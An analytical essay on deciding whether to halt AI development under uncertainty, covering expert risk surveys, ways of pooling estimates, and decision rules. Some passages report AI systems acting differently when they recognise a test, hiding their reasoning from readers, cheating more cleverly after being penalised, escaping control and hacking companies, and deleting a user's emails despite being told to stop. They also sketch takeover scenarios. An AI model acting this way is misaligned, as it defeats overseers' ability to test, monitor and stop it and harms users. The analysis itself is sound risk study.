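This matters for interpreting the incidents of 2026. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* quotes Axios as reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Officials who treated each incident as an independent alarm would be practically certain of danger, but many incidents may have a common cause. Shapshak (2026) reports in *AI safety warnings finally heard* that 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in the Hugging Face case. Their actions are therefore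 closer to one alarm than to 1,200. Shapshak also reports that Anthropic's models hacked four companies and that Google's agents hacked three. Incidents at separate developers are better evidence than repeated incidents at one developer, although the companies use similar training methods.

How strongly an incident counts as evidence of danger also depends on how often safe systems would cause similar incidents. If ordinary software agents with carelessly set permissions would often break into websites, a break-in is weak evidence that the systems could cause a catastrophe. The factor of 16 in the example comes from assumed error rates, and no one has measured such rates for catastrophic danger.

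Tests that find no problems can mislead too, because a system may behave well only when it recognises a test. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell around half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

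A system that recognises a test may not hide dangerous behaviour during it. But if dangerous systems behaved perfectly in half of all tests, the test would catch danger 40 percent of the time instead of 80. One alarm would then raise the probability of danger from 2 percent to only 14 percent, and one month without an alarm would lower it only to 1.3 percent. Because 1.3 percent is still above the break-even probability for a final choice, a clean result would no longer justify continuing.

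Developers can also spoil a test by acting on its results. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise them for cheating. If a company trains a model until the test no longer detects a problem, the model may only have learned to avoid detection.

Frazier and Yu's model also assumes that the deadline is independent of the evidence. AI may violate this assumption, because the abilities that would set off an alarm, such as hacking, may also be the ones that end the chance to recover. If so, an alarm should make officials more worried about the systems and less confident about the time left, and they should act on weaker evidence than the formulas suggest.

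### Evidence that arrives too late

Geoffrey Irving's TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 3, 2026) argues that the fundamental disputes about AI safety will probably remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent, without claiming precision, and thinks development should be paused now.

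In terms of the deadline table, Irving thinks there may be no useful tests left. If so, the decision is again a one-time choice, with a break-even probability of 1.1 percent in the running example. His argument therefore does not depend on his 50 percent estimate. Someone who put the danger at 5 percent should also favour a halt if they agreed that no decisive evidence would come in time, that L is 100 times C, and that the halt would probably work.

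Experts who have thought about these questions for years still disagree. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August debate between Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping AI development. Yudkowsky said he expected that making superintelligence safe was beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Both think the danger is serious, but they do not agree on how to remove it.

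The evidence may also be harder to obtain as systems improve. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Irving lists four skills a superintelligent system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts from people, and coordinating many agents. He says concealment is increasingly common in the most capable models. A system with all four skills could appear safer as it became more dangerous.

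A weakness in the argument is that it could support halting almost any technology, because anyone can claim that proof of danger will arrive too late, and nothing that happens beforehand would refute the claim. Irving's case rests on specific reasons why AI is different, such as concealment, and people who reject those reasons need not accept his conclusion. His argument also leaves open whether researchers would learn enough during a pause to settle the disputes.

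One response is to look for evidence in smaller harms. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) points out that the usual way to judge forecasts, setting a deadline and waiting to see who was right, does not work well for the death of all humans. A project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook instead has AI systems forecast harms of different sizes, beginning with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the smaller forecasts, and the results may tell them something about larger risks. This works best if large harms grow out of small ones, and would work badly for a system that avoided causing trouble until it could win.

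An uneventful year would also be weak evidence against the warnings. Suppose someone thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right, one who gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe in 2027 and one who gave 1 percent. If no catastrophe happens, their confidence in the more worried forecaster should fall only from 50 to about 45 percent. Mowshowitz warns that some people will treat an ordinary 2027 as proof that the warnings were wrong.

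### Whether warnings will come in time

The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman thinks warnings will come early enough. In Liron Shapira's interview with him, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, Korman said that bad things can happen without causing extinction, "and then we get an opportunity to stop things". He expects security failures to give people many chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop work on superintelligence. Shapira objected that he could not see anyone at the AI companies with a stop button. Korman replied that someone at another company might tell OpenAI that its systems were out of control, and that the government could destroy the systems if OpenAI could not stop them.

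The Hugging Face attack partly supports Korman's view. Another company alerted OpenAI, which regained control without any catastrophe, and the incident prompted companies to pause some of their work. Korman thinks this is how people learn to control a dangerous technology.

Christiano draws a different lesson from the same attack. He thinks it followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to take full control. He also thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and that society should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to stop later when it matters most. In his view, the attack was a warning about what more ambitious agents could do, and there may not be another before they do it.

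The incidents do little to decide between these views, because under either one we would expect AI systems to cause trouble before any catastrophe. They are better evidence of how quickly people react. One company took about two months to notice that its own agents were out of control, which is alarming if the chance to recover may be gone in six months and much less so if it will last ten years.

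The views differ more clearly in their predictions. If Korman is right, companies will catch escaped agents faster, and their own monitors will catch more of them. If Irving is right about concealment, escapes will take longer to discover as models improve. A fall in reported incidents would fit either view, since escapes might have become rarer or better hidden. Companies could get clearer evidence by staging escapes without telling the staff who monitor their systems, and measuring how long the staff take to notice.

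## What probability should be used when experts differ a hundredfold?

Every formula so far uses p, the probability of danger. Officials who ask experts to estimate p will get answers that differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and months of discussion have barely narrowed the gap. Officials therefore need a way to combine the answers or a way to decide without combining them.

### Tournaments and surveys

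The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either domain experts, who study dangers such as AI or nuclear war, or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* gives 3 percent for the experts and 0.4 percent for the superforecasters.

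*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. One reason may be that nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until long from now. Even then, as Astral Codex Ten points out, humanity's survival would hardly show whether 0.4 or 3 percent was the better estimate.

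Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a discussion that the Forecasting Research Institute held in April and May 2023 between people it had chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters, and the other 11 participants were domain experts worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The final estimates still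 differed by a factor of about 170, and many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their minds.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent in the worried group. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median worried participant expected this in 2045. The two groups gave similar chances, 30 and 40 percent, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm here included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being.

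Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Officials who plan to wait until the experts agree will therefore probably wait beyond 2030.

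The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers for two scenarios. If AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the risk at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the estimates were 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100.

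An official needs one overall figure, which depends on how likely each scenario is. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts predicted on average that in 2030, 28 percent of the panel would say progress had been slow and 23 percent would say it had been rapid. These are predictions of other people's opinions, but if we treat them as probabilities and assume that the risk in the middle scenario is between 2 and 10 percent, the overall risk by 2100 is between 3.8 and 7.8 percent.

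AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It published its latest results in September 2026, from a survey it ran in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The main question was how likely future progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

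In the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers, the median answer to the same question was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion may have been enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

High estimates do not always lead researchers to want a halt. Portfolio also reports that 34 percent of those surveyed in 2024 would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, and another 34 percent if it developed more slowly. Only 9 percent chose "much slower".

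| Study | People asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters / domain experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.4% / 3% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics / worried experts | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% / 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Experts, for slow / rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% / 10% |
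| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% |

Some of the spread comes from differences in what the experts were asked. AI Impacts would count a takeover that left most people alive, but the panel would not. The panel would count a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, even if the rest could rebuild and it was therefore not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Wording also affects the estimates. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when it would be possible to automate every occupation. They gave the first a 50 percent chance by 2042 and the second a 50 percent chance by 2098.

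The choice of people to ask matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk at Harvard. Their mean answer before the talk was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. Public warnings also come from a self-selected group, because people who choose to work on AI safety are more likely than other researchers to think the danger is serious. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But AI researchers in general may lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their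 own field.

Asking AI systems doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, which probably includes reports of these surveys, so officials should not count them as 241 more experts.

### Three ways to combine the answers

Suppose four experts put the probability of danger at 0.1, 1, 5 and 50 percent. If L is 20 times C and a halt has a 90 percent chance of working, the break-even probability is 5.6 percent. Whether officials should halt depends on how they combine the four estimates.

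The mean is 14 percent. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 3 percent. The geometric mean of the odds is 2.6 percent, found by converting each probability into odds (5 percent becomes 5 to 95, or 0.053), multiplying the four odds together, taking the fourth root and converting the result back into a probability. Only the mean is above the break-even probability.

| Rule | Combined estimate | If the lowest expert said one in a billion | If the highest expert said 90% |
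|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14% | 14% | 24% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.6% | 0.09% | 4.5% |

The choice of rule matters when L is between about 8 and 42 times C. Above that range all three rules favour a halt, and below it none does. The choice can also matter with real survey data. With L at 20C, the 2023 AI Impacts median of 5 percent is just too low for a halt, while the mean of 16.2 percent is well above break-even. By the 2024 round, both figures were high enough.

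The argument for the mean follows from the expected-loss formula. If officials think each of the four experts has a one-in-four chance of being right about how AI works, the overall probability of danger is the mean of their estimates. An expert who is probably wrong but might be right about a terrible outcome should still affect the decision. The drawback is that one expert can dominate the result. The expert who said 50 percent contributes 12.5 of the mean's 14 percentage points, and it makes almost no difference whether the most sceptical expert says one in a thousand or one in a billion.

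The median protects against exaggeration, because an expert cannot move it by making an extreme estimate more extreme. This is useful in a survey where some people may answer 50 percent when they mean that they don't know. But it can also hide a real danger. If 51 experts said 1 percent and 49 said 90 percent, the median would be 1 percent, and few officials would be comfortable ignoring the other 49.

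The geometric mean of the odds treats the experts as people taking imperfect readings of the same quantity. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, found that a method based on averaging the logarithms of the odds did better than several common alternatives, including on real geopolitical forecasts. The rule also works neatly with new evidence. An alarm that multiplies the odds of danger by 16 raises the combined estimate from 2.6 to 30 percent, whether the officials combine the estimates before or after the alarm. With the mean, combining first gives 72 percent and combining afterwards gives 39. (Someone who favours the mean can reply that an alarm should also increase trust in the experts who thought one likely. Once the officials adjust the weights for this, both orders give 72.)

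A single very low estimate can drag the geometric mean down, as the table shows, and an estimate of zero makes the combined probability zero regardless of the others. Answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so nobody could apply the rule without first changing or removing some of them.

The best rule depends on why the experts disagree. If they were all estimating the same thing with random errors, the median or the geometric mean would be sensible. But the adversarial collaboration suggests that they hold rival views of how the world works. Its sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. At most one of these views is a good guide to AI. That favours the arithmetic mean, but it isn't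 a reason to weight the views equally.

To use a weighted mean, officials must state how much they trust each group. When L is 20C and the two estimates are 0.12 percent and 20 percent, the weighted mean reaches the break-even probability if the worried group gets 27 percent of the weight. With the geometric mean of the odds, that group needs 73 percent. Since neither group has proved to be the better forecaster, it would be hard to justify giving the worried group a weight below 27 percent or above 73 percent.

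### Doubts about very low estimates

Some estimates of danger are too low to take literally. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. When a scientist argues that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually far higher than that. In one of their examples, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

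If t is the chance that the argument is sound, s is the probability it gives and f is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is

ts + (1 − t)f.

Suppose an expert argues that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 percent. Officials are 90 percent sure that the argument is sound, and without it they would estimate 5 percent. Their estimate should be 0.59 percent, about six times the expert's figure. If the expert had said one in a billion, their estimate would still be 0.5 percent, because almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

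This does not show that the true risk is high. A sceptic can reply that f should also be tiny, because most technologies have not come close to ending humanity. If f is 0.2 percent, the overall probability is only 0.11 percent. Officials would still have much the same disagreement, but about f. The formula is most useful against experts who claim great precision without saying what they would believe if their argument failed.

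The same doubt applies to high estimates, but its effect is usually smaller. If an expert says 50 percent, and officials again put 90 percent trust in the argument and use a fallback of 5 percent, their estimate is 45.5 percent. Even with a fallback of 1 percent, their estimate would fall below the break-even 5.6 percent only if their trust in the argument were below about 9 percent. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure of a catastrophe faces the problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg describe, because if the argument is flawed, the chance that humanity survives could be much higher than the claimed 0.1 percent.

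Distrusting an argument for a high estimate can be reasonable. A commenter on the adversarial collaboration argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade good forecasters is probably wrong too. If a prediction of catastrophe depends on six steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before, it has only a 26 percent chance of being true. The worried participants argued instead that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. If survival depends on six safeguards all working, each with an 80 percent chance, the same arithmetic gives it a 26 percent chance. Counting steps helps only after the two sides agree on whether catastrophe or survival requires more things to happen.

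Applying the same doubt to all four experts brings the rules' results closer together. If officials place 90 percent trust in each estimate and otherwise fall back on 3 percent, the mean falls from 14 to 13 percent and the geometric mean of the odds rises from 2.6 to 3.6 percent. Only the mean is still above the 5.6 percent threshold for a halt.

### Wider ranges for higher stakes

Combining expert estimates into a single number hides the disagreement between them. Brian Hill's *Confidence and Decision* (2013) proposes keeping the disagreement, and Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) develops a similar approach. In this confidence approach, the decision-maker has several nested ranges of probability and is more confident that the truth lies in the wider ones. Higher-stakes decisions require more confidence, and therefore a wider range.

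Joe Roussos, Bradley and Roman Frigg applied the approach to hurricane insurance in *Making Confident Decisions with Model Ensembles* (2021). There are many hurricane models, and they give different results. An insurer setting prices could use a few of the best models for a minor decision and more of them for a major one.

When L is 20C, the expected loss is 20pC from continuing and C + 2pC from halting. One common way to use a range of probabilities is to choose the action whose highest expected loss across the range is smaller. If officials do this with a narrow range of 2 to 5 percent, the highest expected loss is 1C for continuing and 1.1C for halting, so they continue. If the stakes are high enough that they use the full range of the four experts' estimates, from 0.1 to 50 percent, the highest expected losses are 10C and 2C, so they halt. The experts' estimates are the same in both cases,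 but at higher stakes the officials take the most worried expert into account.

The approach does not automatically favour halting when a needless halt could also be ruinous. If experts also disagree about h, the chance that the halt itself causes a catastrophe, high stakes require a wide range for h too. If p ranges up to 50 percent, the officials should continue if the range for h extends beyond 40 percent. If p ranges up to only 20 percent, an upper limit of about 13 percent for h is enough to justify continuing. Officials who widen the range for the dangers of AI but keep a narrow one for the dangers of a halt are assuming much of their conclusion.

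Under a stricter version of the approach, officials prefer one action to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. Neither continuing nor halting meets this test, because continuing is better at 0.1 percent and halting is better at 50 percent. Officials then need a default, or an option that puts less at risk, such as a one-year halt that they can lift.

The main weakness is that no formula determines how much confidence a given decision requires. Hill leaves this to the decision-maker's own attitude, so an official can choose a wide range to support a halt or a narrow one to oppose it. Agreeing on the ranges before a crisis would reduce this problem. AI also has no equivalent of the hurricane models, which scientists can compare with past storms. Officials would have to build their ranges from opinions, for example by using the middle half of survey answers for ordinary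 decisions and the middle 90 percent for grave ones. If they included every answer, the range would run from 0 to 100 percent, and they might as well use a rule that needs no probabilities.

### When one party can act alone

All of these methods assume that someone collects the estimates and makes one decision. But several companies and governments can act on AI separately, without first combining their views. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes the result using the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. If any one of them can publish alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, even if all of them want only what is best for the world.

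The danger grows with the number of developers who can launch a system. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will launch it is 41 percent. With 20 developers, the chance is 88 percent. Shared errors weaken the effect, since developers who all make the same mistake are little different from one developer.

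Suppose that the four experts each run an AI company or a government department. The break-even probability is still 5.6 percent.

| Who decides | Estimate that settles the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company may launch | 0.1% | Launch |
| All companies must agree to launch | 50% | No launch |
| Any one department may order a full halt | 50% | Halt |
| All departments must agree to a full halt | 0.1% | No halt |

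Who has the power to launch can matter more than the size of the catastrophe. If L were 1,000 times C, the break-even probability would be 0.11 percent and three of the four companies would refuse to launch. The fourth, which estimates the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, would still launch.

A halt can suffer from the same problem. If ten authorities could each shut down the whole industry, and each had a 5 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake, there would be about a 40 percent chance each year of at least one needless shutdown. At present the curse is probably much stronger for launching, because one dangerous launch could affect everyone, while a company that halts alone does not stop its rivals and a state can halt only the systems it controls. Other officials can also correct a mistaken halt, unless it has already caused irreversible damage. The most worrying case is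 a government that tries to halt a rival's AI programme by force. The government with the highest estimate of the danger would be the most likely to attack, even if every other government thought the attack a mistake.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone when others in the same position disagree. They suggest the group could discuss the decision and share its evidence, or each person could ask what the others' reluctance implies about the evidence. A company that puts the danger at 0.1 percent and learns that its three rivals put it at 1, 5 and 50 percent should wonder whether it has missed something.

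Conformity could also be fatal if the expert who said 50 percent has noticed a real danger but goes along with the other three. The principle is also harder to apply when people want different things. Companies earn money by launching, so their mistakes will tend to favour launching even if they share all their evidence. An outside body may have to make the decision.

That body's decision procedure determines how it pools its members' estimates. If each member votes to halt when their own estimate exceeds the break-even probability, and the majority decides, the body is in effect using the median. In the example, three of the four would vote to continue. If the members instead averaged their estimates and compared the average with the break-even probability, they would order a halt.

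## What should be done when no probability can be trusted?

Pooling expert estimates makes sense only if they contain information about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that they do, although he has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," he told CNN, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If he is right, officials need a way to decide that does not depend on trusting p.

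### The case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of human extinction from AI. Car insurers estimate risks by counting past accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory for AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert (75th percentile of the experts) and a fairly relaxed superforecaster (25th percentile of the superforecasters) differed at least a hundredfold.

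More data may not bring analysts' estimates closer together. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that observations of an asteroid eventually outweigh an analyst's initial assumptions. But analysts who disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI is can look at the same data and still disagree as much as before.

Forecasters usually earn trust through their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a track record is almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scores higher, we would need roughly 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule. That assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough, or about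 1,000 if every event had less than a 1 percent chance. A forecasting organisation could manage 1,000 such questions, but skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI is safe enough for companies to expose them to it. Their essay also claims that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked whether the same uncertainty applies to that claim, and doubted that anyone could be confident of it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a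 defensible way to settle disputes when evidence is insufficient, but it does not help determine how dangerous the systems are.

Two authors in the Breakthrough Journal criticise the scenarios as well as the numbers. They call misalignment "incoherent" because people apply the term both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks the rules to solve a problem. They also think extinction is the wrong standard. A 2025 RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill billions. Both authors consider human misuse of AI a far more obvious danger than rebellious machines.

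Their argument changes the inputs to the decision, but the decision still has to be made. The probability p refers to an outcome, whether or not anyone calls the cause misalignment. If the most likely disaster is a tenth as bad as extinction but ten times as probable, continuing has the same expected loss. They also say that every high-profile incident happened while developers were testing a model's limits. That fits the Hugging Face attack, but not the agent that deleted its user's emails while the user was telling it to stop.

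### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose officials accept the criticism and refuse to name a probability. Let C be 1 and L be 10, and let a full halt work with probability 0.9. A half-measure, such as halting training while existing systems keep running, halves both C and the chance of working. The table shows the loss from each choice. In its last column, the systems are safe but a full halt sets off a war or an economic collapse.

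| | Systems dangerous | Systems safe | Systems safe, but a halt causes collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Half-measure | 6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Continue | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the collapse aside for now, if officials did put the probability of danger at 5 percent, the expected loss would be 0.5 from continuing, 0.78 from the half-measure and 1.05 from a full halt. Continuing would be best because 5 percent is below the break-even probability of 11 percent.

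Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced into decision theory, means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst-case losses are 2 for a full halt, 6 for the half-measure and 10 for continuing, so officials who follow maximin choose the full halt.

Minimax regret, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each action with the best one in hindsight. If the systems are dangerous, a full halt is best, and the regret is 10 − 2 = 8 for continuing and 4 for the half-measure. If the systems are safe, continuing is best, and the regret for a full halt is 1. The largest regret is therefore 1 for a full halt, 4 for the half-measure and 8 for continuing, so officials who minimize their largest regret halt under this rule too.

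Neither rule uses the 5 percent, so both would favour a halt even if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Ignoring the probability is useful if nobody can tell 5 percent from one in a billion, but reckless otherwise.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that officials end up rejecting can also change their choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a fourth option, speeding AI up, which would bring a gain of 9 if the systems are safe and a loss of 14 if they are dangerous. If officials chose anything else and the systems were safe, they would now regret missing that gain. The largest regret becomes 10 for a full halt, 9.5 for the half-measure, 9 for continuing and 12 for speeding up, so officials would switch from halting to continuing. Maximin avoids this problem because the new option does not change the worst outcomes of the first three.

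### How the list of scenarios decides the answer

If a collapse is included among the possible outcomes, the worst loss from a full halt rises to 12, while the worst loss stays at 6 for the half-measure and 10 for continuing, so maximin favours the half-measure. Minimax regret does too, because the largest regret is 12 for a full halt, 6 for the half-measure and 8 for continuing. Officials have admitted that a collapse is possible, but nobody has learned anything about how likely it is.

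The choice depends just as much on how bad they imagine the collapse to be. The next table shows the choice under each rule, assuming that in a collapse the half-measure always loses half as much as a full halt.

| Loss from a full halt that causes collapse | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Full halt | Full halt |
| 4 to 6 | Full halt | Half-measure |
| 6 to 16 | Half-measure | Half-measure |
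| 16 to 20 | Half-measure | Continue |
| Above 20 | Continue | Continue |

Without stating any probabilities, a supporter of AI can justify continuing by including a scenario in which a secret data centre leads to nuclear war, and an opponent can justify a full halt by omitting it. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while including it gives it as much influence as any other. The choice of scenarios therefore affects the decision as probabilities would, but it is harder to dispute because nobody has to defend a number.

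### Using a range of probabilities

Rules between expected loss and maximin let officials treat some scenarios as less likely than others without choosing a single probability for each. The best-known one comes from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989). Officials find each action's highest expected loss across a range of probabilities, then choose the action for which that loss is lowest. This rule also settled the example of the four disagreeing experts.

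If the probability of danger lies between 1 and 20 percent and nobody considers a collapse, the highest expected losses are 1.2 for a full halt, 1.6 for the half-measure and 2 for continuing. Officials choose the lowest of these, so they halt. If a halt might also cause a collapse, with a probability between 0 and 5 percent, they still halt. If that upper limit is 10 percent, the losses become 2.3 for a full halt, 2.15 for the half-measure and 2 for continuing, so they continue. Officials can now argue about whether 5 or 10 percent is the right limit, which is better than arguing about whether to mention a collapse at all. With a range from 0 to 100 percent, the rule becomes maximin again.

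Someone still has to choose the range. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. He imagines a six-sided die with one star and two blanks showing and three sides hidden. One side is certainly a star, so what he calls the Belief in a star is one in six. As many as four sides could be stars, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. The gap between the two numbers reflects how much we don't know.

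A single probability does not show the gap between Belief and Plausibility. An expert who says 25 percent may have strong evidence that the chance is one in four, which makes both Belief and Plausibility 25 percent. The expert may instead have almost no evidence either way, in which case Belief could be 0.1 percent and Plausibility 99.7 percent. Lohn shows that even a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent could consistently give a Plausibility of 50 percent.

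This makes Plausibility a risky substitute for the top of a range, and Lohn himself warns that it is not always an upper bound on probability. A cautious official who used it that way would halt on the sceptic's advice, because 50 percent is far above 11 percent. The less the experts knew, the stronger the case for a halt would seem. Lohn acknowledges that ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers". Still, his two extra questions help to find out whether experts disagree about the evidence or about how much of it is missing.

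*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) offers a less abrupt rule. The decision-maker weights each possible probability by how likely it is to be the true one, then penalises actions whose expected loss varies a lot across those probabilities. Suppose officials think there is an 80 percent chance that the true probability of danger is zero and a 20 percent chance that it is 25 percent, for an average of 5 percent. They could penalise variation by squaring each expected loss before averaging, or penalise it more heavily by cubing each one.

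| | Expected loss if p is 0 | Expected loss if p is 25% | Plain average | Average of squares | Average of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 1 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.11 | **1.19** |
| Half-measure | 0.5 | 1.88 | 0.78 | **0.90** | 1.42 |
| Continue | 0 | 2.5 | **0.50** | 1.25 | 3.13 |

The lowest figure in each of the last three columns is in bold. Officials who are indifferent to the uncertainty continue, those who dislike it somewhat take the half-measure, and those who dislike it strongly halt. If officials compared only expected losses, the half-measure would never be the sole best choice, because its expected loss is exactly halfway between the other two. It becomes attractive as a hedge against the uncertainty. But the rule requires a weight for each possible probability, and officials who distrust the probabilities are unlikely to trust the weights.

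### Testing a plan against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND describe a method that became known as robust decision making. Analysts run a plan through many computer-generated futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to deal with those conditions and run it again. They want a plan that works acceptably in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

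RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California. They found that the agency's plan would do badly mainly if a drier climate coincided with less rain soaking into the ground and less imported water arriving. The agency could then watch for those changes and prepare extra measures without first agreeing on how likely they were.

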